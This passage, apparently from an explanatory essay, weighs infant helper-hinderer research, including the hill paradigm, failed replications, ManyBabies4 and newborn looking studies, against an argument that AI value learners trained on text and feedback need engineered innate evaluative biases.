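# What infant social evaluation research implies for whether AI value learners need innate priors

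## The argument from infants to machines

Infant social evaluation is the tendency of babies who cannot yet talk to look at, reach for or otherwise favour some agents over others because of how those agents treat third parties. Some psychologists think this tendency is innate and that adult morality develops from it. If they are right, AI systems that learn their values from human text and ratings may have a problem, because they start without the tendency.

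The best-known evidence comes from a puppet show, which a baby watches from its mother's lap. As Begley describes it in *The wisdom of babies*, a curtain opens on a green wooden slope, and a wooden block with big googly eyes tries to climb it. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the staging in more detail. The block, called the Climber, is usually a red circle. It easily climbs a shallow incline to a landing, wiggles back and forth there, and then starts up a steeper incline. It gets a third of the way up before coming back down, and two thirds of the way on its second try before coming down again. It slows on each ascent and speeds up on each descent, as though pulled by gravity. The experimenters fix its pupils so that it looks uphill the whole time.

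On the Climber's third try, another block appears. In one version, the Helper, say a blue square, enters from below and bumps the Climber twice, pushing it to the top, where it bounces for several seconds. In the other, the Hinderer, say a yellow triangle, enters from above and bumps the Climber twice, pushing it down the steep part, and the Climber rolls end over end to the bottom. For other babies the square and the triangle swap roles, so that a preference for blue squares isn't mistaken for a preference for helping. The two versions alternate until the baby's attention fades.

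In Hamlin's 2015 procedure, which used videos of the show, the baby then chooses between the two shapes. The parent turns the chair away from the screen, closes their own eyes and holds the baby firmly around the lower belly, which helps babies reach. An experimenter who does not know which shape did the helping lowers a board with foam copies of the shapes about 30 centimetres apart and asks, "Who do you like?" The first shape that the baby touches while looking at it counts as the choice. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom first reported the experiment, now known as the hill paradigm, in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). They found that babies of six and ten months tended to reach for the Helper.

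Neither block has ever done anything to or for the baby, so the baby is an unaffected third party. The science journalist Jason Goldman quotes the 2007 paper, which treats this position as one crucial component of genuine moral judgment.

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system's goals fit human goals. Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, points out in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas* that parents have always faced a version of it. They raise intelligent, autonomous beings who mostly come to share their values but can also revise or reject them. Gopnik credits caregivers for this, but the hill paradigm suggests that parents might succeed partly because children already tend to prefer helpers. If so, an AI company that copied everything good parents do could still fail if its system lacked that initial preference.

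### Four terms

A prior is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions or goals over others before it has seen the data. For example, a doctor who hears a cough in January suspects a cold before tuberculosis. In a machine, the prior may be in the architecture (which parts connect to which), the learning rule (how the system changes after an error), the reward, or the values of its internal numbers when training begins.

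The doctor got her prior from earlier patients, so a prior need not be innate. Something is innate if it is present without having been learned from experience of the thing in question. It can still change, be incomplete or appear after birth. A child's second teeth, for example, arrive at about six without instruction, and a brace can still move them. Psychologists who defend innate morality mostly mean something this modest. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, note that even present-day nativists, who think humans evolved a moral sense, hold that cultural learning elaborates it.

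A value learner is an AI system that acquires its goals or standards of conduct from data about people instead of having them all written in. A simple example is a mail program that learns what its owner considers junk from what she deletes. As Gabriel explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), moral principles are hard to specify formally, so some researchers have looked for ways to avoid specifying them, such as letting a system learn by imitation or apprenticeship.

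A reward function is the rule that turns what happens to a learner into the signal that training increases. A sticker chart that gives a child one sticker per tidy room is an example. The child soon discovers that hiding everything under the bed also earns a sticker. Other reward functions can likewise reward behavior that their designers didn't intend.

### Where a language model's values come from

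The value learners that matter most at present are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their training starts with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict human-written text. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). A learning algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. The numbers start out random, and nobody sets them to favour helpers.

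Nobody tells the model during pretraining which sentences are admirable, either. But people praise, blame, apologise and take sides throughout the text, and a model can't predict such text well without learning those patterns. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, cites the role of human text in training as the reason to expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default.

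A freshly pretrained model continues text. It needs further training to reliably answer questions or decline requests. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe the standard sequence in *Value Drifts*. Developers first collect instructions paired with high-quality responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same kind of learning as pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

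Next comes training on human feedback: adjusting the model toward outputs that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate more highly. In the classic version, people look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each response a score r, and the fitting assumes that the scores relate to the choices like this:

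P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If response A scores two points more than response B, they should prefer A about 88% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty that grows as its output probabilities move away from what they were before this stage. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The reward function is therefore learned too, as an estimate of what a certain group of raters would pick. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the recorded choices, but the information still comes from people comparing pairs of responses.

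Some developers also train on written principles. Anthropic presented its early version of this method as a way to give a model explicit values, whereas large-scale human feedback sets them only implicitly. Anthropic says Claude models use the constitution it published in January 2026 to write conversations in which the document might be relevant, responses that fit it and rankings of possible responses. The company can then train later models on this material. OpenAI trains its models toward a comparable document, the Model Spec, and tests them against it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives as one reason for writing such a document that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make in ethics. It also concedes that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

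Here, "text and feedback" includes written principles, because they reach the model as more text to learn from and more rankings to fit.

### The argument

People who want AI systems to have something like a child's starting point seldom lay out the whole argument in one place. Put together from its parts, it goes:

1. Infants favour helpers over hinderers before experience could have taught them to.
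2. Human values depend on that unlearned bias: the same upbringing without it would not produce them.
3. Whatever human value acquisition needs, an AI learner of human values needs too.
4. Text and feedback do not supply the bias.

Therefore, if an AI system is to learn human values, its designers must engineer the bias in.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. Suppose an AI system learned human values although its designers engineered nothing in. By (2), people need the bias to acquire human values, so by (3) the system needs it too, and must have it. Since no designer put it there, it must have come from the text and feedback, but (4) rules that out. This assumes that a system gets such a bias either from its training data or from its designers, and not by luck, which seems safe enough for language models trained in the way just described.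 So a critic who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

Premise (2) can be true only if premise (1) is, because human values can't depend on an unlearned bias toward helpers if infants don't have one. But (1) could be true even if (2) is false, since babies might have the bias and grow up into moral adults for quite different reasons.

It is easy to read (1) as weaker than it is. The staging of the hill paradigm guarantees that the baby has had no dealings with these particular blocks. It can't guarantee that the baby has learned nothing relevant at home, where for six months people have been feeding it, lifting it and fetching things that it couldn't reach. Only the broader claim, that no experience of that kind explains the preference, is any use to the argument. Hamlin's own wording is careful here. In UBC's *Kindness counts*, a university news item on a later study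 of newborns, she calls it "very unlikely they've learned this entirely from experience", and the "entirely" leaves room for a good deal of learning. (Researchers also still dispute whether the original finding replicates.)

The gap between the research and the argument is wider for (2). The 2007 paper proposed that the capacity "may serve as the foundation for moral thought and action". A stronger hypothesis is that infants have a moral core: unlearned, specifically social or moral capacities from which adult morality develops. Even that does not establish (2), because adult morality could develop from such a core and still have been able to develop from something else. (2) also claims that a hypothetical child who had an ordinary upbringing but lacked the bias would end up without human values. Developmental psychologists differ on how plausible that is. According to Dahl and Srinivasan,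 socialisation theorists concentrate on how parents and others lead children to adopt the values of their culture, while constructivists think that children work out their moral views by making sense of their dealings with other people. A constructivist could agree that the preference infants show in the hill experiment is unlearned and still reject (2).

Premise (3) extends the argument from children to machines, but it is false as a fully general principle. Children need to hear or see people using a language to learn their first one, whereas language models learned theirs from text files. The premise's supporters must mean something narrower, such as that any learner needs the same kind of push toward the right values when the evidence would fit several. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) makes a similar move from humans to machines. It argues that artificial agents need a conscience, and that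 developers should work out how to give them one by looking at how humans acquire theirs, in stages from infancy to adulthood. But machines differ from children in obvious ways. Anthropic compares shaping Claude to raising a child and then lists differences, including that the company has much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and that it has a commercial incentive.

That leaves (4), which is about what the training data contain and what a model can learn from them. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot produce a really moral AI, because knowing good from evil takes understanding and current systems only process information. Someone could also accept (4) on the narrower ground that a model might learn to predict which block people will call nice without being inclined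 to side with it.

Rejecting a premise removes this reason for building a bias into a value learner, but there could be others.

### Three positions

The first broad position is to engineer priors by deliberately building evaluative biases into AI systems. Its supporters accept the argument's conclusion, though often on grounds other than the hill paradigm. *Super Co-alignment* traces morality to the care of offspring and to social instincts that all mammals share, and concludes that a sense of self and a capacity for empathy must be part of a superintelligent system's development. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) had earlier suggested that systems inferring what people want from their behavior be given a set of "value primitives", which research on the neural and cognitive basis of moral reasoning might help to specify.

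Others would rely on large-scale learning. They reject premise (3) because they think a system with enough data and computation need not start where a human infant starts. They usually cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that general methods using more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. People who rely on learning can still be selective about what the system learns from. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) criticizes developers for adding values after the fact, and proposes including them in the training corpus from the start, in a curated order and as something like first-person experience. It explicitly compares this to bringing up a child, but the model would learn its values from the corpus, without being given an inborn preference.

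The remaining position is that the training data already contain the priors, which amounts to rejecting (4). This position is compatible with everything the infant researchers say. On this view, evolution gave people a bias toward helpers, people with that bias wrote the text, and a model that learns to predict the text picks up the bias. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls this route "Pattern Absorption" and distinguishes it from deliberately instilling values through constitutions and human feedback. If it works as described, a language model doesn't need to watch puppets help or hinder each other, as the infants did, because folk tales are full of strangers who help or hinder the hero.

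## Do infants favour helpers before they could have learned to?

Premise (1) claims both that infants favour helpers and that they do so before experience could have taught them to. Most of the research is about the first claim. It began in 2007, when Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that all 12 of their six-month-olds and 14 of their 16 ten-month-olds reached for the Helper. If babies reached at random, all 12 six-month-olds would choose the Helper in about one in 4,000 experiments.

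To test whether babies simply like whatever pushes things upward, the researchers showed new groups of babies similar pushes, but replaced the Climber with a red block without eyes. These babies chose the upward pusher and the downward pusher equally often, as Hamlin recounts in her 2015 paper. Babies of this age treat self-propelled movement as a sign that something is an agent, and the block never moved by itself, so they had no reason to think it wanted to go anywhere.

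### The bouncing objection

The two events differed in more than direction, because the Climber also bounced at the top of the hill after the Helper's push. Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested in 2012 that babies enjoy bouncing and reach for whichever block they associate with it. In their own version of the show, they varied when the Climber bounced. Ten-month-olds preferred the Helper when the Climber bounced only at the top, after being helped, and the Hinderer when it bounced only at the bottom, after being pushed down. When it bounced both times, the infants chose at random.

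Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that Scarf's babies may never have realised that the Climber wanted to go up. The Climber's pupils were loose, so it looked downhill for much of the show. It went up and down at the same fast speed, without visible struggle. It also kept climbing between the Helper's bumps and started down before the Hinderer touched it. A baby who didn't recognise the Climber's goal wouldn't see the Helper as helping, and something like bouncing could determine its choice.

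Hamlin tested this reply in 2015 by showing the original videos to 24 babies aged 6 to 11 months and Scarf's videos to another 24. The Climber bounced at the top after being helped in both sets, so if bouncing explained the babies' choices, both groups should have preferred the Helper. But 20 of 24 babies chose the Helper after the original videos, and only 9 of 24 did after Scarf's. A second experiment separated bouncing from gaze. Some babies saw a Climber that gazed uphill and never bounced, and others saw one that bounced but had loose pupils instead of a fixed uphill gaze. Hamlin reports that the preference for the Helper depended on the gaze.

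This is good evidence that bouncing does not explain everything. But Hamlin's account leaves unclear why Scarf's own videos, with the bounce at the top, produced a preference for the Helper in Scarf's laboratory and none in Hamlin's. Colour could be part of the reason. Hamlin had only one set of Scarf's videos, in which the Helper was always a red triangle and the Hinderer always a yellow square, so a liking for yellow squares would have lowered the number of infants who chose the Helper. Small differences between laboratories could also matter a lot in this kind of experiment.

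### Other laboratories

Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried to repeat a different puppet show by Hamlin and Wynn. A lion puppet struggles to open a transparent box with a rattle inside. One dog puppet helps it lift the lid, and another slams the lid shut. In the original study, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helpful puppet. In the repeat, 15 of 24 (63%) did. The group then asked Hamlin for advice and tried again with new experimenters and new puppets. They played soft music, put animal stickers on the curtain and followed her script for offering the choice. In this second attempt, 12 of 24 babies (50%) chose the helper.

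Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment and worked even more closely with Hamlin. She and Brandon Woo supplied the animations, and the main experiment began only after she had watched recordings of pilot sessions and confirmed that the procedure was close enough to the original. Of 32 babies, 16 reached for the helper. Woo and Hamlin had found that 23 of 32 did so when they used the same animations in their own laboratory.

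The repeat differed from the 2007 study in ways that might matter. Its babies were 14 to 16 months old, and each saw exactly six events, whereas the original babies watched until their attention had dropped by half. Attention in the repeat dropped by only 22%, so perhaps the babies hadn't taken in who did what, although those whose attention had dropped further were no more likely to choose the helper.

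Schlingloff and colleagues also list earlier attempts, which had mixed results. Cowell and Decety found no preference for the helper when they showed one-year-olds the hill scene, and Nighbor and colleagues found none in babies of 5 to 16 months. Scola and colleagues did find one in children between one and three, using a show in which one puppet drops a ball and another either gives it back or doesn't.

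Margoni and Surian pooled 26 published and unpublished studies in a 2018 meta-analysis and found that 68% of the children chose the prosocial character. Their estimate fell to 64% after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish positive results more often than null ones. They also found that Hamlin and her collaborators tend to get larger effects than independent laboratories. Salvadori and colleagues quote Hamlin's own tally, in which 179 of 215 babies (83%) chose the helper across three different shows.

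Hamlin's laboratory may well get stronger results than others because her team is better at getting babies to make a considered choice. A baby who is slumped or distracted may grab anything. But expert handling is hard to tell apart from habits that inflate a result, and two other groups still got weaker results after she advised them.

The failed replications were also too small to settle much. With 24 babies, a two-tailed test shows a significant preference for the helper only if at least 18 choose it. If the true rate were 64%, that would happen less than one time in five. Salvadori's first attempt found 15 of 24, almost exactly what a 64% rate predicts. At the same rate, 16 or fewer out of 32 would choose the helper about 7% of the time.

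### ManyBabies4

Distinguishing a rate of 64% from chance takes hundreds of babies, and in January 2025 the ManyBabies4 collaboration published a study of that size, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues). Researchers in 37 laboratories on five continents ran a standardised version of the hill paradigm. They preregistered the study, committing to their methods and analyses in advance. They tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Hamlin was a co-author, as were Schlingloff and Tatone, who had failed to replicate her result.

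In the social condition, 49.34% of the infants chose the Helper. In the nonsocial condition, where an inanimate object replaced the Climber, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. If the infants were responding to helping, the first figure should have been clearly higher than the second, but it was slightly lower.

How surprising would this be if 64% were the true rate? Only two ways of dividing 567 infants between the conditions give both of those percentages. Either 149 of 302 infants in the social condition chose the Helper, or 187 of 379 did. The smaller group is the weaker evidence, so take that one. At a rate of 64%, the expected number choosing the Helper is

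0.64 × 302 ≈ 193,

with a standard deviation of

√(302 × 0.64 × 0.36) ≈ 8.3.

The count of 149 is 44 below the expected number, or more than five standard deviations. The exact binomial probability of 149 or fewer is about one in seven million, and that of 187 or fewer out of 379 is about one in 250 million.

This calculation assumes that each baby independently had the same 64% chance of choosing the helper. Laboratories differ, and allowing for that would make the result somewhat less improbable, but still very unlikely. More importantly, 64% was an average over several kinds of show, and ManyBabies4 tested only one. The calculation therefore rules out a 64% preference only in this version of the hill paradigm. A much weaker preference is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval around 149 of 302 runs from about 44% to 55%.

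The laboratories excluded 44% of the infants they tested, and defenders of the original finding could object to this. The rate is high, but infant studies often lose many babies. Hamlin excluded 30 of 78 (38%) in the 2015 experiment that supported her, and Schlingloff and colleagues excluded 19 of 51 (37%). Another possible objection is that many of the babies hadn't watched for long enough. The *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025), which restated one analysis without changing the conclusions, reports no main effect of whether infants had reached the set drop in attention.

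Lucca and colleagues conclude that babies' preference for helpers is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or doesn't exist. That seems right for the hill scenario, but babies may still prefer helpers in other situations, and some newer evidence suggests that they do.

### Eleven-month-olds and inconsistent puppets

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used the dropped-ball scenario to test 141 eleven-month-olds over Zoom in three preregistered experiments. They measured which puppet each baby looked at more. In the first experiment, one puppet always returned the ball and the other always took it away, and the babies looked more at the one that returned it.

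The other two experiments made the puppets slightly inconsistent. In one, a puppet behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. The babies looked more at the mostly helpful puppet in one preregistered analysis but not in others. They also didn't look longer when the puppet changed its behavior, so they may not have noticed the change. In the last experiment, the inconsistent act came first, and the babies showed no preference. Two earlier papers had reported similar failures in babies up to a year old, though one of them found that babies of 15 to 18 months succeeded.

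If eleven-month-olds can evaluate only characters who always help or always hinder, the preference would rarely be useful to them at home, where everyone does both. The same parent fetches a ball in the morning and takes away the scissors in the afternoon.

Woo and colleagues say that the overall preference for prosocial characters stays robust when meta-analyses include the failed replications. But the first meta-analysis they cite, by Margoni and Surian, is seven years older than ManyBabies4, so it can't include that study's null result. Woo and colleagues' own positive result is useful, but it doesn't cancel the null result, because they used a different show and a different measure.

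In any case, results from eleven-month-olds reveal little about whether infants favour helpers before they could have learned to. Infants that age have been helped at home for most of a year, and could have extended what they learned there to puppets. Even the youngest babies in this research were about three months old.

### Five-day-olds

*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on five-day-old babies. Newborns can't reach for a puppet, so the researchers measured where the babies looked. Each baby saw two looping videos side by side in two trials of up to a minute each, and a coder who didn't know the condition timed how long the baby looked at each video.

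The characters were plain grey balls without faces. In the first experiment, one video showed a ball approaching another ball and staying close, and a second video showed it approaching and then moving away. The second experiment used a simplified hill. One ball twice tried to move up a slope and slid back, and then a second ball either pushed it to the top from below or pushed it to the bottom from above. The third experiment repeated the second with new babies and a preregistered plan.

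| Experiment | Time on prosocial video | Time on antisocial video | Looked longer at prosocial video | Same count in non-social control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approach or avoid | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Help or hinder | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Help or hinder, repeated | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 | none run |

In the non-social controls, the moving ball did exactly the same things, but the other ball was inert. To check the videos, the researchers had asked students to describe them. The students used social terms in more than 95% of their descriptions of the social versions and in about 10% of those of the controls.

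This is much better evidence for the second half of the premise than anything from older babies. Fetuses can learn some sounds and tastes, but it is hard to see how newborns could learn the difference between helping and hindering on a slope during five days in a maternity ward. Newborns also have other social leanings, such as looking longer at faces than at scrambled faces and becoming distressed when another newborn cries. Geraci and colleagues also cite research that found signs that newly hatched chicks avoid an aggressor more than its victim, even though the chicks had never seen anything relevant.

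There is little evidence so far. Only 36 newborns saw the social versions of helping and hindering, and the same team tested all of them. The third experiment has no control because the first author moved to another university and lost access to newborns, a risk the team had noted in its preregistration. The repeat therefore confirms only half of the comparison. The looking pattern also differed between experiments. In the second experiment, the whole difference came from the first trial (27.5 seconds against 12.8), and the babies looked about equally at both videos in the second trial. The third experiment showed no such change between trials.

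The inert-ball control also leaves open at least one simpler explanation: newborns may look longer at helping because they find it easier to watch movement continue in the same direction. The first ball starts to move up in both videos. It then continues up in the helping video, but the push sends it down in the hindering video. Newborns would show no such preference in the control, because the inert ball makes no movement of its own to continue or reverse. A further control with self-propelled balls that don't touch might separate this explanation from a response to helping.

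### Discriminating, preferring and judging

These results, which researchers often describe as social evaluation, support three claims of different strength. A baby discriminates between helping and hindering if it responds to them differently in any way. It prefers helpers if it is drawn to them because of what they did. It judges morally if it takes the helper to have acted well or the hinderer badly. A baby can discriminate and prefer without judging morally, as when it tells lemon juice from sugar water and prefers the sugar water.

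The newborn study is decent evidence that newborns can tell the two events apart. Whether it also shows a preference depends on why they looked longer at the prosocial one. Geraci and colleagues interpret the longer looking as a preference, which is a natural reading when two videos compete for a baby's attention, but people also look longer at things that confuse or surprise them. Older babies, who see the events one after another, don't look longer at helping. In Hamlin's 2015 study, they watched the original helping and hindering events for an average of 10.8 and 10.7 seconds. Researchers don't conclude from this that older babies are indifferent to helping. They look instead at which character the baby chooses afterwards. Nobody offered the newborns that choice, and they looked longer at a whole event involving two balls, not at a helper after the event had ended.

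Reaching for a puppet is a more direct sign of preference, but infants in ManyBabies4 did not reach for the helper more often than the hinderer. Looking at the puppets after the show, as Woo's eleven-month-olds did, is less direct than reaching, but it at least concerns the individual characters.

The experiments relevant to moral judgment are those that separate intentions from outcomes. Eight-month-olds reportedly prefer a character who tries to help and fails over one who tries to hinder and fails. Ten-month-olds reportedly prefer helpers only when the characters knew what the protagonist wanted. Babies also seem to prefer a character who thwarts a previous hinderer to one who helps it. If these results hold up, babies' preferences depend on more than who is nearby when something good happens.

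Still, babies might prefer those who mean well without judging that they did right. This could be just a social preference for anyone who goes along with another agent's goals. Geraci and colleagues say that whether infants' earliest responses are moral remains "very much an open question", and that the experiments designed to answer it are complex and mostly involve babies from late in the first year onward. Most of these experiments also rely on the same reaching measure as the hill paradigm, so they are subject to the same doubts about replication.

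### How much confidence premise (1) deserves

Premise (1) could be true even if babies make no moral judgments, because it requires only a preference. But supporting it requires a single group of babies who both prefer helpers and could not have learned to. Older babies provide the better test of preference, but they have had plenty of time to learn. For newborns, who have had almost no time to learn, the evidence of a preference consists of where 36 of them looked.

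ManyBabies4 suggests, as one explanation for its null result, that the preference for helpers develops later than expected. This is hard to reconcile with the view that newborns already have the preference at five days and older babies reveal it by reaching. Reaching may be a poor measure at six months, or the newborns may have been responding to something simpler than helping. Both seem quite possible at the moment.

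Newborns with very little experience probably attend differently to some helpful and unhelpful interactions. Premise (1) has to be stronger for the argument to work: infants must have a real preference for helpers that no experience explains. That is somewhat less likely than not, though this is a rough judgment. A newborn experiment as large as ManyBabies4 that included the inert-ball control could change the estimate a lot in either direction.

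## What kinds of evaluative bias could be built in

The plausibility of premise (2) depends on what the unlearned bias toward helpers is. Evolution might have given babies something like the thought that helping is good, but a much cruder mechanism could also make a baby reach for a helpful block. The table lists five candidates, starting with those that have the least moral content.

| What is built in | In an infant | Nearest counterpart in an AI system |
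| --- | --- | --- |
| A bias of attention | Looking longer at faces or at certain kinds of movement | Training data that contain far more of some things than others |
| A reward or aversion | Pleasure at a smile, distress at another baby's cry | A term that designers write into the reward function |
| A general learning rule | Linking things that tend to occur together | The algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers after an error |
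| A conceptual framework | Sorting events into agents, goals and help | An architecture with separate parts for tracking agents and their goals |
| Moral content | Taking helping to be good and hindering to be bad | A rule of conduct that designers write directly into the system |

Any of these biases could contribute to a baby reaching for the Helper. A baby with only an attentional bias might watch the Helper more because the Helper moves in step with the Climber, and then pick the block it has looked at most. A built-in reward could work through the Climber's bounce. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) raises the possibility that infants read the bounce as happiness and like the Helper because they associate it with that happiness. A baby with a general learning rule might have found at home that people who push things toward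 it also bring milk. A conceptual framework would let the baby understand that the Climber wants to reach the top and the Helper is getting it there, but a baby could understand this and still not care. If moral content is built in, the baby favours the Helper because it helped.

Attention alone probably doesn't explain what older babies do. *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants' Sociomoral Evaluations* (Soleimani, Tan and colleagues) describes earlier research with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. That research linked babies' responses to these shows to motivational and social processes, but not attentional ones. There is also a hint that aversion comes before liking. In an early study by Hamlin's group, three-month-olds looked less at a hinderer than at a neutral character, but no more at a helper than at a neutral one. If that holds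 up, the earliest bias is against hinderers, which isn't quite what premise (2) describes.

### The moral core

The moral core is the most ambitious of the rival accounts. Hamlin (2013), in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, compares it to the basic understanding of objects and numbers that some psychologists think infants have without specific experience. She expects such a core for evolutionary reasons. Groups of unrelated people gain a lot from cooperating, but only if they can deal with members who take without giving. Hamlin argues that this requires people to be inclined to help others even when it leaves them somewhat worse off, able to identify and dislike the uncooperative, and willing to punish them or to support others who do.

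Hamlin finds early signs of concern for others, a preference for those who help, and a willingness to punish. Newborns react to others' distress, babies choose helpful puppets, and toddlers under two take treats from a puppet that has hindered someone. Hamlin also found that babies as young as five months prefer characters who thwart a hinderer. Most of these babies were first-born, so she presumes that many had never seen anyone punished.

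Her best evidence for a conceptual framework is an experiment with ten-month-olds. A puppet repeatedly grasps one of two toys while two other puppets, the Lifters, watch. Then the puppet loses access to both toys. One Lifter raises a door so the puppet can reach the toy it had chosen, and the other raises a door to the toy it had avoided. Babies strongly preferred the first Lifter. They showed no preference if the Lifters had been offstage during the grasping, or if only one toy had been present, so that the grasping revealed no preference. Since both Lifters moved identically, the babies can't have been choosing based on the type of movement. They apparently took account of what the puppet wanted and whether the Lifters could have known.

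That is impressive if it replicates, but it is stronger evidence for concepts of agents and goals than for moral content. Hamlin suggests that babies may like those who harm hinderers because they think hinderers deserve it, or because they like the enemies of their enemies. She leans toward the second explanation, and that preference could be useful to a member of any faction, including a bad one. Another candidate for the framework has even less moral content. In *Cognitive Representations of Social Relationships and their Developmental Origins*, Thomas proposes that humans have core knowledge of types of relationship, such as sharing freely, ranking by authority and keeping things equal. A baby could use these categories to work out who is close to whom without approving of anyone.

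Woo, Tan and Hamlin (2022), in *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core*, define the core more cautiously, as primitive abilities to understand and evaluate morally relevant actions that "do not rely wholly on socialization and learning". On their account, upbringing expands the core and doesn't have to build morality from scratch. They also report findings that fit poorly with the idea of the core as a single package. Infants reportedly prefer helpers from about three months, but they don't seem to expect strangers to help. By contrast, they expect equal shares within the first year but mostly don't prefer the fair distributor until the second. Woo and colleagues suggest that the core may represent fairness and help differently. The same pattern might also appear if babies picked up their expectations and preferences from separate sources.

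Even on the moral core account, much has to develop after birth. In one experiment that Woo and colleagues describe, a puppet struggled to open a box with a toy inside, and the toy then moved to a second box. Eight-month-olds preferred a puppet who opened the first box, and 15-month-olds preferred one who opened the second. The younger babies apparently thought the struggling puppet wanted to open the first box, whereas the older ones realised that it wanted the toy. An inborn bias toward helpers would therefore be of limited use until babies could work out what people are trying to do.

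### A network that learns to favour helpers

Benton and Lapan (2021) argue in *Moral masters or moral apprentices?* that babies could acquire the preference without any moral core. They built a connectionist model, a simulated network whose links change in strength with experience. Its learning mechanism is domain-general, so it could also learn about cups or dogs.

In this explanation, a baby sees many actions at home. Some are concordant, as when one person copies another or moves along with them, and others are discordant. People who act in concord tend to be people one can interact with, and the baby learns this pattern as a second-order correlation, a link between two things through a third. (A child who knows that spoons go with bowls, and bowls with porridge, may come to link spoons with porridge.) In the puppet show, the Helper moves with the Climber and the Hinderer moves against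 it, so the baby expects the Helper to be the better partner for interaction and reaches for it.

In five simulations, the network reproduced the pattern of results from four papers by Hamlin and her collaborators, including the original hill experiment, the shows with the box and the ball, and the preference for characters who harm hinderers. Benton and Lapan also cite experiments by Powell and Spelke, who found that babies of four to five and a half months looked longer at characters that copied another character's sound than at characters that made a different one. In a version of the hill show, 12-month-olds reached for the character that imitated the Climber.

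This account still needs several things that the baby doesn't learn. One is the learning rule itself. Another is a way to pick out agents and register whether their actions match, since the mechanism is sensitive to what agents do. More importantly, the baby must want company, because otherwise expecting a block to be good company gives the baby no reason to reach for it. Benton and Lapan have replaced an inborn preference for helpers with an inborn interest in interaction, or at least their account needs one. They argue against built-in moral content and can accept most of the other rows of the table.

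Woo and colleagues object that concordant movement explains only some of the findings. Six-month-olds prefer a character who steps between an attacker and a victim to one who moves elsewhere, though neither character imitates anybody. The Lifters are also a problem for this explanation, because their movements were the same. These are good objections to an explanation based on movement alone, but a network with richer input might be able to account for both cases. The simulations also show only that learning could produce the preference if infants have the experience that the modellers assumed. Nobody knows how often a typical three-month-old sees people acting in concord, or sees anyone helped or thwarted. Woo and colleagues call for researchers to find out, because if the preference is learned, babies with different experience should have different preferences.

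The moral core account and the connectionist model were both meant to explain a strong preference for the Helper in the hill show. ManyBabies4 later found no such preference, so reproducing the 2007 result now counts for less in either account's favor.

### Morality from dealings with other people

Constructivists such as Audun Dahl pay more attention to ordinary family quarrels. When a toddler hits his sister over a toy and she cries, for example, a parent may ask him how she feels. According to Woo and colleagues' summary of this tradition, such conversations get children to think about how their actions affect others. Dahl has also studied how insistently mothers forbid infants to harm others.

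Benton and Lapan's network picks up correlations, whereas Dahl's toddler forms a view about hitting and can later disagree with his parents about it. But the constructivist account also needs something built in. If his sister's crying didn't bother the toddler and he had no interest in what other people thought, it is hard to see how the conversation would help him form that view. The built-in part could be quite small, perhaps some distress at others' distress, an interest in people and a general ability to learn.

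Woo and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how parents handle these episodes correlate with differences in children's moral development. This supports the constructivist account but isn't evidence against a moral core, because Hamlin also expects upbringing to matter. To decide between the accounts, we would need to know how morality develops in children who get the conversations but lack the early preference.

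### How a small bias can teach a rich concept

If the inborn part is small, it has to be able to produce something much larger, as research on vision illustrates. Babies learn early to recognise hands, which is difficult for a computer program because hands constantly change shape and don't stand out in an image. *From Simple Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a program that learns to find hands in ordinary videos without labels.

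They gave the program a simple cue that they call a mover event. A moving region of the image touches a still region, and the still region then moves or changes. A hand that picks up a cup produces such an event, and the program can detect it without knowing what a hand or a cup is. It then learns in stages:

1. It treats the region that did the moving as a probable hand, and learns from many such regions what hands look like.
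2. It follows these hands as they move on, which provides pictures of them in other positions.
3. It learns where hands usually are in relation to the rest of the body. It can then recognise an unfamiliar hand shape from a familiar posture, and the new shape helps it find hands in unfamiliar postures.

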